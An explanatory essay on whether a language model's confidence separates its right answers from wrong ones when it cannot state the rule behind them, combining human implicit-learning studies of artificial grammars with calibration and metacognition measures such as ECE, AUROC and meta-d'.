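# Whether a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy when it cannot explain how it got the answer

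## Performance, explanation and confidence, and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Such programs can translate, write code and sort documents well, but when asked how they arrived at an answer, they may give an empty or plainly wrong explanation. People who rely on the answers then use the confidence given with each one to decide what to check. AI researchers don't yet know whether that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones when the explanation has failed. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since 1967, when Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for picking up the structure of an environment without being able to report it.

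In an invented example, a model reads sixty short strings of letters, each labeled valid or invalid, and then labels a hundred new ones, getting 94 right. When the experimenter asks for the rule, the model writes that valid strings begin with M. The real rule is that valid strings contain the same letter twice in a row. Applying the model's stated rule to the same hundred strings would give about 55 correct labels.

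Accuracy is how often the labels are right, here 94%. Articulation is stating the rule or method behind one's answers. We test such a statement by checking whether it fits what the model does, and the model's explanation here doesn't. The model's confidence is still unknown. It may have attached lower confidence to its six mistakes than to its 94 correct labels, or it may have attached 99% to everything, and we can't tell which from its accuracy or its bad explanation.

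### Knowing that an answer is right, and knowing why

The terms for this gap come from experiments in which people learn artificial grammars, which are made-up rules for ordering letters. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott divide what people learn in these experiments into two parts. Structural knowledge is knowledge of the rule or features that make an answer right, for example, that an M can start a string, which letters can repeat, or what a remembered string looked like. Judgment knowledge is knowledge of whether a particular answer is right, for example, that MVXVV has the same structure as the training strings.

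A person can be aware of a judgment but not of the structure behind it, as with their native language. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, points out that most native speakers speak fluently and are very good at spotting mistakes, but cannot say what rules they follow. They know a sentence is wrong, often with complete certainty, but can't say why. Dienes and Scott call this state intuition. When people are unaware of the judgment as well, they feel they are guessing, even if their guesses are better than chance.

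A learner may be able to make judgments it cannot explain because it stores structure in a form that produces judgments but not verbal descriptions. In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes suggests that such structural knowledge may sit in the connection weights of a neural network, where it acts in a single step as activation flows through. The strength of the activation can then serve as a rough sign of how good the resulting judgment is. Turning the weights into a statement such as "some letter appears twice in a row" is a separate task, which the network doesn't need to perform to make the judgment.

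A language model is literally a neural network, so the idea carries over easily, perhaps too easily. In psychology, "knowing" involves awareness, and judgment knowledge is conscious if the person has the thought that they know. Researchers who measure confidence in models mostly don't claim that models have this awareness. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, leave open whether models monitor themselves or only mimic people who do. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, defines monitoring by function, as an internal signal that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and likens this to how psychologists study confidence in animals. On that reading, a model has judgment knowledge if some signal in it or from it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Its structural knowledge is whatever in the network makes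 the answers right, which need not resemble a rule a person would recognise. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the possibility that an accurate model computes a complicated function that has no logical operators and can't be described in a short sentence.

### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, common chunks of characters, so the model receives tokens rather than letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a name that reaches the model as D/EEP/SEE/K. A rule about doubled letters is therefore harder than it looks, since the two Es of "SEE" are inside one token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the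 text, and repeats the process for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values let less probable ones through more often.

For a task with two labels, a language model may need to predict only one token to answer. For example, it assigns a probability of 0.91 to "valid" and 0.08 to "invalid", and the program prints "valid". Every answer therefore comes with a probability, but the model doesn't have to state a rule to produce it. If the experimenter then asks for the rule, the model runs the same procedure on a longer text that includes the question. It produces a likely continuation, which may or may not depend on the computation that produced the labels.

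Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers train it on example conversations and on rewards for replies that people or automated graders prefer. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, and it can change both the model's probabilities and how it words its certainty. Fine-tuning on a narrow task works similarly, with examples of that task. Chain of thought is text in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so these steps can help the model reach the answer. But the steps are also output, and even a plausible chain can leave out what led to the answer.

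### What "cannot explain" covers

"The model cannot explain its answer" can mean at least three things, and a test of confidence will mean something different for each.

In the mildest failure, the model states no rule and replies that it isn't sure or that the strings "look right". In people, such a reply is only weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. Dienes notes that subjects may keep back what they are unsure of, may forget it before they are asked, or, if they compared each item with remembered examples, may think the experimenter only wants to hear about rules. Researchers still use such reports with these limits in mind. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how people learn patterns of tone change in speech, collected them by questionnaire after the test. With a model, it is also possible that post-training taught it to decline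 such questions, or that a different prompt would bring out an answer.

Stating a wrong rule is a more informative failure, and it can be tested fairly cleanly. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built labelling tasks from simple rules over strings of five words or digits, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of examples outside the prompt. Some of those examples resemble the ones the model has seen. Others contain deliberate alterations, such as a misspelled or capitalised key word, because many rules give the same labels for ordinary strings and differ only on unusual ones. They judge the explanation against the model's behaviour, so one that differs from the experimenter's rule still passes if it matches the model's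 labels. In the invented case, the initial-M rule matches neither the experimenter's rule nor the model's labels.

A model can state a rule that passes the test but is false. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to use the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" but could be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". If no test string contains "zyrpluk", the stated rule would predict every label and still misdescribe the computation. They also note that a model may state the correct rule simply because it is the most likely continuation of the prompt, given the text about rules in the training data. They therefore treat success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and suggest looking inside the network to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

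I don't think a behavioural experiment can avoid counting some wrong explanations as correct. When an experimenter sorts rules into "stated correctly" and "not stated correctly" by checking their predictions, some rules in the "correct" group will fit the labels but misdescribe what the network did.

That may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a label within the tested range, but outside that range the rule and the network can diverge without warning.

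### Four ways to read confidence

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. For a one-token label it is a single number. For an answer of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ to a question $x$, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

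$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

Cacioli uses the logarithm of the same quantity. This measure is continuous and requires nothing extra, but it depends on wording as much as on truth. A model that is certain of a fact but could phrase it in five ways will spread its probability over all five, so Cacioli calls it a measure of fluency. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses a variant that avoids part of this problem. It shows the model a candidate answer, forces a choice between "True" and an alternative, and records the probability of "True".

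Verbal confidence is the number or phrase that the model gives when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. The same paper asks for a number from 0 to 100 in two ways, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. This is the reading closest to what psychologists collect from people, and anyone with access to a chat window can get it. It is also coarse. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. Some of the lost detail is recoverable if one looks at the probabilities behind the number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has models express confidence as a digit $d$ from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the scale, and averages over the digits the model might have written:

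$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the digit 9 stands for a confidence of 0.95 and the digit 7 for 0.75, a model that gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4 would print "9", which means 0.95. The average confidence, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.87.

Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence without asking the model how confident it is. The experimenter runs the same prompt $n$ times at a temperature above zero and counts how often the most common answer appears. If 17 of 20 runs give "valid", confidence is 17/20, or 0.85. In psychology, Dienes writes that a system can be "sure" of a judgment without representing itself as sure, and that one sign of this is making the same judgment on repeated trials. Agreement among samples seems to measure roughly that kind of sureness, whereas verbal confidence measures how sure the system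 says it is.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher records the activations on many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, fits the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that activations can carry signals of truthfulness that the generated text does not express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that report near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions, while probes on the same questions do clearly better than chance. But a probe has an advantage over the model because the researcher trains it on answers already marked right or wrong. Its success shows that the network contains information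 about correctness, but not whether the model's outputs draw on that information.

How a study measures confidence often depends on how much access the researchers have to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods: 16 need the model's internal states or probabilities, and 11 need only its text. Different measures can also disagree, so a claim that a model's confidence does or does not track its accuracy is incomplete without specifying the measure used.

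### Calibration, sensitivity and the two criteria

When a subject gives a confidence value for every answer, we can measure both calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. For example, a perfectly calibrated subject is right on 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates the subject's correct answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. Servajean and Servajean describe a participant with perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration, who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one.

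The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins $b$ by confidence, takes the gap between the share correct and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

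$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For sensitivity, the common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\right)$$

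A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no ranking information, and 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

Cacioli gives an example of how badly ECE can mislead on its own. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. Model A's ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Model B's ECE is 0.16, which looks poor, but its AUROC is 1, so it is the better model for deciding which answers to check.

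Psychologists working on implicit learning use two other tests, both of which start from a subject's confidence ratings. The guessing criterion takes only the answers that the subject calls guesses. If accuracy on them is above chance, the subject knew something without knowing that they knew it, and researchers take this as a sign of unconscious judgment knowledge. With $k$ correct out of $n$ guesses and a chance rate $q$, the probability of doing at least this well by luck is

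$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,q^{i}(1-q)^{n-i}$$

The zero-correlation criterion uses all the answers. If accuracy is above chance but the correlation $r$ between confidence and correctness is zero, the subject cannot tell knowing from guessing, and this too counts as a sign of unconscious judgment knowledge. Dienes insists on computing the correlation within each subject, because a correlation across subjects also reflects personality, since some people are both bold and good at the task. Pooling answers from several models creates the same problem.

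Dienes acknowledges that both criteria can go wrong, and neither is a definition. People may say "guess" when they have a faint inkling, in which case good performance on the guesses proves little. Dienes's conference talk *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* took up a related objection from the psychologist David Shanks. Ratings contain noise, so a set of trials chosen for its low ratings will include some on which the subject was more aware than the rating shows. A missing correlation is also ambiguous, because it can arise when subjects who feel they know nothing vary their ratings at random to avoid repeating themselves, or when conscious and unconscious knowledge happen to be equally accurate.

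If a language model reports 95% confidence in every answer, it never reports a guess that could be examined, and the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy is undefined because its confidence never varies.

### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 300 two-choice judgments and gives one of three confidence levels each time. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
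|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ("guess") | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| 70% | 120 | 78 | 42 | 65% |
| 90% | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 300 | 204 | 96 | 68% |

Mean confidence (68.7%) is close to accuracy (68%) only because the model's calibration errors cancel in the average. Its confidence is 12 points too low on its guesses, 5 points too high at 70% and 10 points too high at 90%. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the errors cannot cancel: (100 × 0.12 + 120 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.10) / 300 = 0.087.

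For the AUROC, there are 204 × 96 = 19,584 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 8,084 of these pairs, and 6,656 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 11,412 / 19,584, or 0.58, which is slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

The Brier score is 0.221. A model that reported 68% confidence on every question would score slightly better, at 0.2176. Cacioli mentions that the Brier score splits into parts, and these explain the difference. Confidence that varies with accuracy lowers the score, here by 0.0054, while miscalibration raises it, here by 0.0085. The ratings therefore make the score worse overall, even though they contain real information about accuracy.

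The model's guesses were right 62 times out of 100. A coin would do at least that well with a probability of about 0.01, so the guessing criterion indicates knowledge that the stated confidence missed. Confidence also correlates with correctness across all 300 judgments, with $r$ about 0.14 and $p$ about 0.01, so by the zero-correlation criterion the model's confidence does track some of what it knows. These results are compatible because the guessing criterion uses only one confidence level, while the correlation uses all of them. Dienes calls the combination typical in people. So a model may well know only partly when it is right, and an experiment needs both criteria to show this.

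### Why easier tasks flatter confidence

Whether an AUROC of 0.58 is poor depends on how hard the task was. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, quantifies this dependence. It assumes that each item produces some internal evidence, that the subject picks a label according to which side of a threshold the evidence falls on, and that evidence far from the threshold warrants high confidence. On an easy task, the evidence is often far from the threshold when the answer is right but rarely when it is wrong. Confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones better, and the AUROC rises even if the subject uses the evidence no better.

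Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d'. D' measures how well the subject tells the two kinds of item apart, as the distance between them on the scale of internal evidence, in standard deviations. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would have needed to produce confidence ratings as informative as the subject's. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence available for the choice, and a lower value means that they reflect only part of it. Values above 1 are possible if more evidence arrives after the choice.

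The correction changes conclusions in practice. Servajean and Servajean gave three models three two-choice tasks, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones, with at least 10,000 trials per task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the AUROC differed significantly between tasks, rising and falling with d', but the M-ratio did not. In one comparison across models and tasks, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. They add that recent work has challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is wholly independent of task performance.

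Meta-d' requires a choice between two alternatives, because that is what d' describes, but most questions people ask a language model have many possible answers. Meta-d' can still be calculated if every answer is relabeled as "correct" or "incorrect". Cacioli did this in an earlier version of his paper but later withdrew the result, because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does.

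His replacement is normalised metacognitive information:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, which is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The measure works for any number of alternatives and doesn't assume the evidence follows a particular distribution. In the worked example, the entropy is 0.904 bits and confidence removes about 0.019 bits, or 2%. Small samples inflate the measure, so Cacioli subtracts the value he gets after randomly shuffling confidence and correctness.

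Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often the answers are right but not for how much evidence the task supplied, and for an ideal observer the ratio still rises as the task gets easier. Outside two-choice tasks, it is therefore safer to equalise difficulty when designing the experiment.

### The comparison the question calls for

The direct test would have one model learn many rules from examples. For each rule, the experimenter would record the model's labels, its confidence in each label, and its statement of the rule. The experimenter would score the statement by whether it predicts the model's labels on new strings, then compare sensitivity on rules the model states correctly with sensitivity on rules it doesn't, at matched accuracy.

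Without the matching, the result would mean little, because rules that people can state are often easier. In Dienes and Scott's first experiment, people were right 76% of the time when they attributed a judgment to a rule or a memory, and 65% of the time when they called it intuition or a guess. Under the standard signal detection model, an ideal observer with continuous confidence ratings would have an AUROC of about 0.72 at 76% accuracy and about 0.63 at 65%. Difficulty alone would account for the whole gap between those two values, but an experimenter who found them might conclude that confidence tracks accuracy better when people can explain their answers.

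The gap in accuracy does not always appear. *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, a study of how people learn rhythms, found no evidence that judgments participants attributed to rules were more accurate than those they attributed to guessing. Each experiment therefore needs to measure the size of the problem.

Accuracy can be matched across conditions. Dienes describes a perception experiment in which Hakwan Lau equalised how well subjects detected a stimulus in two conditions, while the share of trials on which they felt they had seen it differed. For language models, one obvious way to match accuracy is to vary the number of labelled examples in the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues varied it from 2 to 128 and found that GPT-3's accuracy rose significantly up to 32 examples and then levelled off. An experimenter could show fewer examples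 of the easy rules until accuracy fell to that of the hard ones, but would then have to ask the model for the rule again, since fewer examples may also make it worse at stating the rule. Sensitivity should be measured within each rule. If confidence were merely higher on easy rules than on hard ones, an AUROC pooled over all the rules would rise even if confidence were no higher for right labels than for wrong ones within any single rule.

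If sensitivity were the same for stated and unstated rules, the model's confidence would not depend on being able to state the rule. If sensitivity fell to 0.5 on the unstated rules while accuracy stayed above chance, the model would resemble a person who meets the zero-correlation criterion. Existing experiments tend to cover only part of this design. Sherburn and colleagues measured accuracy and articulation but not confidence, while Servajean and Servajean measured accuracy and confidence but did not ask for a rule.

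Adding confidence ratings to an articulation test would not be enough to show whether confidence tracks accuracy. Sherburn and colleagues wanted to be sure that the model had learned a rule before asking the model to state it, so they kept only the ten rules on which their fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 100% accuracy on ordinary strings. That is sensible for studying explanation, but it leaves no wrong answers on those strings to compare with the right ones. A test of confidence would need rules hard enough for the model to get a fair number of labels wrong.

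## What people know when they cannot state the rule

Reber (1967) started this field with an experiment in which people memorised strings of letters without being told that the strings followed rules. He had produced the strings with a finite-state grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, where every route from the entrance to the exit spells a valid string. He then told the participants that the strings followed a complex set of rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings into valid and invalid. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that the participants got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%.

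Later experiments reuse two grammars that Reber published in 1969, both built from the letters M, T, V, R and X. Someone who has studied strings such as XMMXM, VVTRVM and VTTTTVM should accept VTVTM and reject VTRRM. The clue is the double R in VTRRM, which appears in none of the training strings from the first grammar, but nobody tells participants to look for pairs of letters.

Reber asked his participants how they did the task and concluded that they could say something true about the grammar, but less than they used. Mathews and colleagues (1989) tested this by having participants sort strings for 800 trials, with feedback, and write complete instructions for the task after every ten trials. Untrained people then followed the instructions and scored well above chance, but always below the people who had written them. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) applied the written rules directly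 to the test strings instead of giving them to a second group, whose own hunches might have raised or lowered the scores. The rules gave 53% correct. The people who wrote them had scored 63%, so the rules accounted for 3 of the 13 points by which those people beat chance.

Dienes and Berry are wary of relying on such reports, partly because people often recall on a second attempt what they missed on the first. Psychologists therefore began asking people, after each answer, how sure they were.

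### How confidence came into the experiment

Chan (1992) told some participants to memorise the training strings and others to look for rules in them, then asked for a confidence rating with every decision. According to Dienes and Berry, both groups classified equally well, but the memorisers were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the memorisers and 0.54 for the rule-searchers. Because accuracy was the same, the difference can't be explained by one group finding the task easier. However, Chan compared ways of studying, and the participants who looked for rules may not have found any.

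In *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, Dienes, Altmann, Kwan and colleagues (1995) adopted and named two tests for unconscious knowledge. The guessing criterion came from research on subliminal perception, and the zero-correlation criterion came from Chan. In five experiments, participants classified strings substantially above chance even when they believed they were guessing. Under some conditions, mainly when the strings were longer than three letters and appeared one at a time, they were also as confident in wrong decisions as in right ones. By the guessing criterion, about a third of the responses rested on knowledge that people didn't know they had. Participants who had studied two grammars could still choose which one to apply, without detectable interference from the other.

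In another of these experiments, some participants had to produce random numbers while they classified. The extra task lowered accuracy on answers in which people had some confidence, but not on answers they called guesses. This is one of the better reasons to think that people reach those answers in a different way, and aren't only being cautious when they call them guesses.

The way people study affects their awareness of what they know. Van den Bos and Poletiek (2015), in *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars in the presence of a semantic reference field*, made the letters stand for shapes and colours, so each string described a train with particular wagons. Participants who had to decode the strings could later tell when they knew something relevant to a judgment, while those who only memorised the strings showed some knowledge they were unaware of. But the decoders were also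 more accurate on the simpler of two grammars, so their better self-knowledge may come partly from having stronger evidence to judge by.

All of this depends on knowing what score to expect by chance. People with no training do not reliably score 50%, because some strings look more orderly than others. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) found that untrained groups in 16 experiments scored from 45% to 60%. An experimenter who compared a score of 57% on the guesses with 50% could mistake a shared preference among letter strings for unconscious knowledge.

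### A feeling of familiarity in place of a rule

If people have no rule to apply, they must be relying on something else, and the leading explanation is familiarity. Scott and Dienes (2008), in *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, tested this by asking people how familiar each string felt. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred familiarity from how similar the strings were or how quickly people processed them.

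Their first experiment had 80 participants. Half only looked at the training strings, and half searched them for rules. Each participant saw 15 strings three times, with five seconds per string, and could not take notes. At test, everyone judged the same 60 strings, 30 from each of Reber's two grammars. Half of the participants had trained on each grammar, so every test string was valid for one half and invalid for the other. Any shared preference for certain strings therefore cancels out, and chance accuracy is 50%.

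For each string, participants answered yes or no, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and chose one of four bases for their answer. "Guess" meant that they thought they were equally likely to be right or wrong. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence in a hunch they could not explain. "Rules" meant that they could state the rule if asked, and "memory" meant that they recalled part or all of a training string. Half of the participants also rated how familiar each string felt, from 0 to 100. Giving this rating did not significantly affect their answers.

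Overall accuracy was 65%, with 61% for those who had looked and 69% for those who had searched. Accuracy by stated basis was as follows:

| Stated basis | After looking | After searching for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 49% | 64% |
| Intuition | 62% | 64% |
| Rules | 63% | 76% |
| Memory | 66% | 78% |

Every figure except the 49% is significantly above chance. By the guessing criterion, only the rule-searchers had unconscious judgment knowledge, though one might expect the reverse because they were trying to learn consciously. The estimate for the other group is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 56%, so that group's guesses may have been modestly better than chance, as they were for a similar group in the second experiment.

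Familiarity predicted the answers well, with an average correlation of 0.68 with saying "valid". Scott and Dienes worried that people might be matching one rating to the other because they gave them seconds apart, so they ran a further experiment with the two in separate blocks. The correlation fell to 0.48, which is still large given that people's familiarity ratings correlated only 0.53 with their own ratings of the same strings on another occasion.

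The feeling also had some basis in the strings, since seven measures of their similarity to the training set together explained 17% of the variation in familiarity. One measure was the pattern of repeated letters, in which 1 marks a letter that repeats the one before it and 0 marks a letter that doesn't, so AABBCC becomes 10101. This pattern stays the same when an experimenter replaces every letter with a different one, which may be why people can apply some of their knowledge to a new alphabet.

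Scott and Dienes then checked whether people relied only on familiarity. They tested whether a string's actual validity helped to predict a person's answer after accounting for how familiar the string felt to that person. If it did, the person must have been using something else as well. Among people who had searched for rules, validity helped a good deal for answers they attributed to rules, somewhat less for answers they attributed to memory, and not at all for guesses. In the group that had only looked at the strings, validity added nothing except a very small effect on intuitions, which the later experiments did not reproduce. People in this group who said they were using rules seem to have made them up during the test from fragments that felt familiar.

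### The calibrated familiarity model

Scott and Dienes explain both the judgment and the confidence by the same feeling. As people go through the test, they form an estimate of how familiar the strings are on average. They call a string valid if it feels more familiar than that and invalid if it feels less. Their confidence depends on how far the string is from the average, and on how well they think they know where the average lies. If $f$ is the familiarity of a string, $\hat{m}$ the estimated average and $\theta$ the distance at which a person starts to feel confident, the model comes to

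$$\text{answer "valid" if } f > \hat{m}, \qquad \text{feel some confidence if } |f - \hat{m}| > \theta$$

where $\theta$ shrinks as the person learns how familiarity is spread across the strings. Scott and Dienes call this learning "calibration", which is a different use of the word from the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

Suppose the average is 50 and a person starts with a threshold of 15. When a string feels like a 58, they answer "valid" but call it a guess. Thirty strings later, the threshold has dropped to 5, and they give the same answer to another string that feels like a 58, now with some confidence. The feeling is equally strong and equally good evidence both times, but at first the person didn't know that a difference of 8 points was worth trusting, which is how accuracy can come before confidence.

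The first experiment supports the model's account of confidence. Confidence correlated 0.48 with how far a string's familiarity was from the participant's average, and the later experiments gave 0.46 and 0.44. These correlations don't measure whether confidence is accurate. On this model, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that very familiar and very unfamiliar strings are easier to judge correctly. When familiarity comes from something unrelated to the grammar, it distorts both the judgment and the confidence. Scott and Dienes mention that a string may feel familiar because it contains a person's initials. Dienes and Berry describe a stronger case, in which Whittlesea and Dorken (1993) had people pronounce the strings of one grammar and spell out those of another. When a test string fitted both grammars, people tended to assign it to the "spelling" grammar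 if they had just spelled it and to the "pronouncing" grammar if they had just pronounced it.

In Experiment 2, Scott and Dienes tested whether the threshold moves, using 160 participants. They estimated the threshold from how widely the familiarity of a person's guesses spread around that person's average. The spread shrank from 0.72 standard deviations in the first twenty trials to 0.67 and then 0.59. Nobody told the participants which of their answers were correct, so they were learning how much a difference in familiarity meant from the strings alone.

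Half of the participants also saw messages claiming that most people are underconfident and asking them to report even the smallest amount of confidence, such as 51%. They labelled 12% of their answers as guesses, compared with 33% for the other participants. Their guesses were less accurate (48% compared with 56%), although overall accuracy was almost the same (61% and 60%). So when participants had to cut down on guesses, they kept the label for their worst answers and gave some confidence to the better ones. They must have had some information about which guesses were better, and their ratings would not have shown it without the messages. An earlier study by Twyman and Dienes used gentler encouragement, which reduced guesses only from 20% to 16% and did not change how accurate the guesses were.

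In Experiment 3, Scott and Dienes tested whether people know that they are using familiarity. They added "familiarity" to the list of bases and replaced "guess" with "random selection". They also told the 80 participants to report confidence separately from the basis, so that someone could say "I went by familiarity and have no confidence in the answer". Familiarity was the most common basis, reported for a third of all answers, and 77 participants reported it at least once. Participants attributed 61% of the answers they had no confidence in to something other than random selection, and 20% to familiarity. For the no-confidence answers attributed to familiarity, familiarity ratings correlated 0.49 with whether the strings were valid, though that figure comes from only 11 people.

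Many of the "guesses" in such experiments may therefore not be blind. People notice that one string feels more familiar than another and choose on that basis, without knowing that familiarity is a good guide. When they said they had chosen at random, their accuracy was 51%, no better than chance, but familiarity still influenced their choices, with a correlation of 0.34. Scott and Dienes add that in four other studies they found above-chance accuracy on answers people called random.

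### Confident answers with no reason

"Intuition" is the closest human match to a correct answer that a model can't explain. It was the most common basis in the first experiment, at 38% of answers. Comparing intuitions with guesses shows whether confidence tracks accuracy here, because people can't give a reason for either and the two differ only in how sure people feel. The figures for the second experiment include only participants who used all four bases.

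| Group | Guess | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, looked | 49% | 62% |
| Experiment 1, searched | 64% | 64% |
| Experiment 2, read | 56% | 57% |
| Experiment 2, searched | 56% | 62% |
| Experiment 2, read, urged to be confident | 47% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, searched, urged to be confident | 51% | 63% |

Intuitions were never less accurate than guesses, and were about 7 points more accurate on a simple average of the six groups. But the gap ranged from 0 to 13 points and did not vary consistently with the type of training. In the first experiment, only the people who had looked showed a gap, while in the second, without the messages, only those who had searched showed more than a small one.

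If "guess" and "intuition" are treated as two levels of confidence and weighted by how often people used each, the first row gives a rough AUROC of about 0.56. These answers were right only 57% of the time, and an ideal observer with such weak evidence would also reach about 0.56. The second row gives 0.50, while an ideal observer at 64% accuracy could reach about 0.62. Both rows' AUROCs come from group averages, so they mix differences between people with differences between answers, and the gap between them could easily be noise.

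The third experiment added "familiarity" to the bases participants could choose for their answers. Among people who used every category, answers attributed to familiarity were right 59% of the time, and those still labelled "intuition" only 52%, the same as random selection. The differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the possibility that some of the better intuitions in the earlier experiments had a reason that people could recognise on a list but had no way to report before.

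People's choices might also reveal their confidence. *Using measures of metacognition to assess the acquisition of implicit and explicit knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants could sometimes skip a trial. If people can tell their good judgments from their bad ones, they should skip the bad ones and do better on the trials they take. The participants had learned the grammar and reported explicit knowledge of it, but they did about equally well whether or not they could skip. Either their sense of being right was a poor guide to whether they had judged a particular string correctly, or they didn't use it to decide when to skip.

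### Whether the tests catch everything people know

David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994) made the best-known attack on claims of unconscious learning. They argued that knowledge can be called unconscious only if the test of awareness meets two conditions. The test must measure exactly the knowledge that produces the performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. They concluded that no study of implicit learning had satisfactorily met both conditions.

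Their first condition matters a lot in artificial grammar experiments, because people may be using something much simpler than the grammar. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested whether participants knew which pairs of letters were allowed. When invalid strings contained only allowed pairs in the wrong places, people judged them very badly, though still better than chance. In another experiment, the pairs that people could consciously recognise were enough to account for their performance on a standard test. Such participants seem unable to explain their correct answers only because the experimenter expects an explanation in terms of the grammar. Dulany and colleagues (1984) made a similar point by asking people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marked parts predicted how well each person classified the strings, with no significant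 error.

Dienes and Berry accept much of this. They agree that direct questions bring out a good deal of what people know about letter strings, and that nobody had convincingly shown otherwise. But people who trained on whole strings also knew more than letter pairs, since they could transfer their knowledge to a new kind of material and people who trained on isolated pairs could not. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, studied grammars that nest one clause inside another, as in "the dog who chased the cat barked", where "dog" and "barked" belong together despite the words between them. They report that people acquired unconscious knowledge of such long-distance relations, beyond what they could have learned from neighbouring words.

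The main reply to Shanks and St. John is that their tests establish something different from what confidence ratings do. Their tests establish whether a person can produce the knowledge when prompted, while confidence ratings establish whether the person knows they are using knowledge rather than guessing. Someone who picks the right letter pair on a recognition test but thinks they guessed has the knowledge and is unaware of using it. That awareness matters more for deciding whether to rely on a person's confidence.

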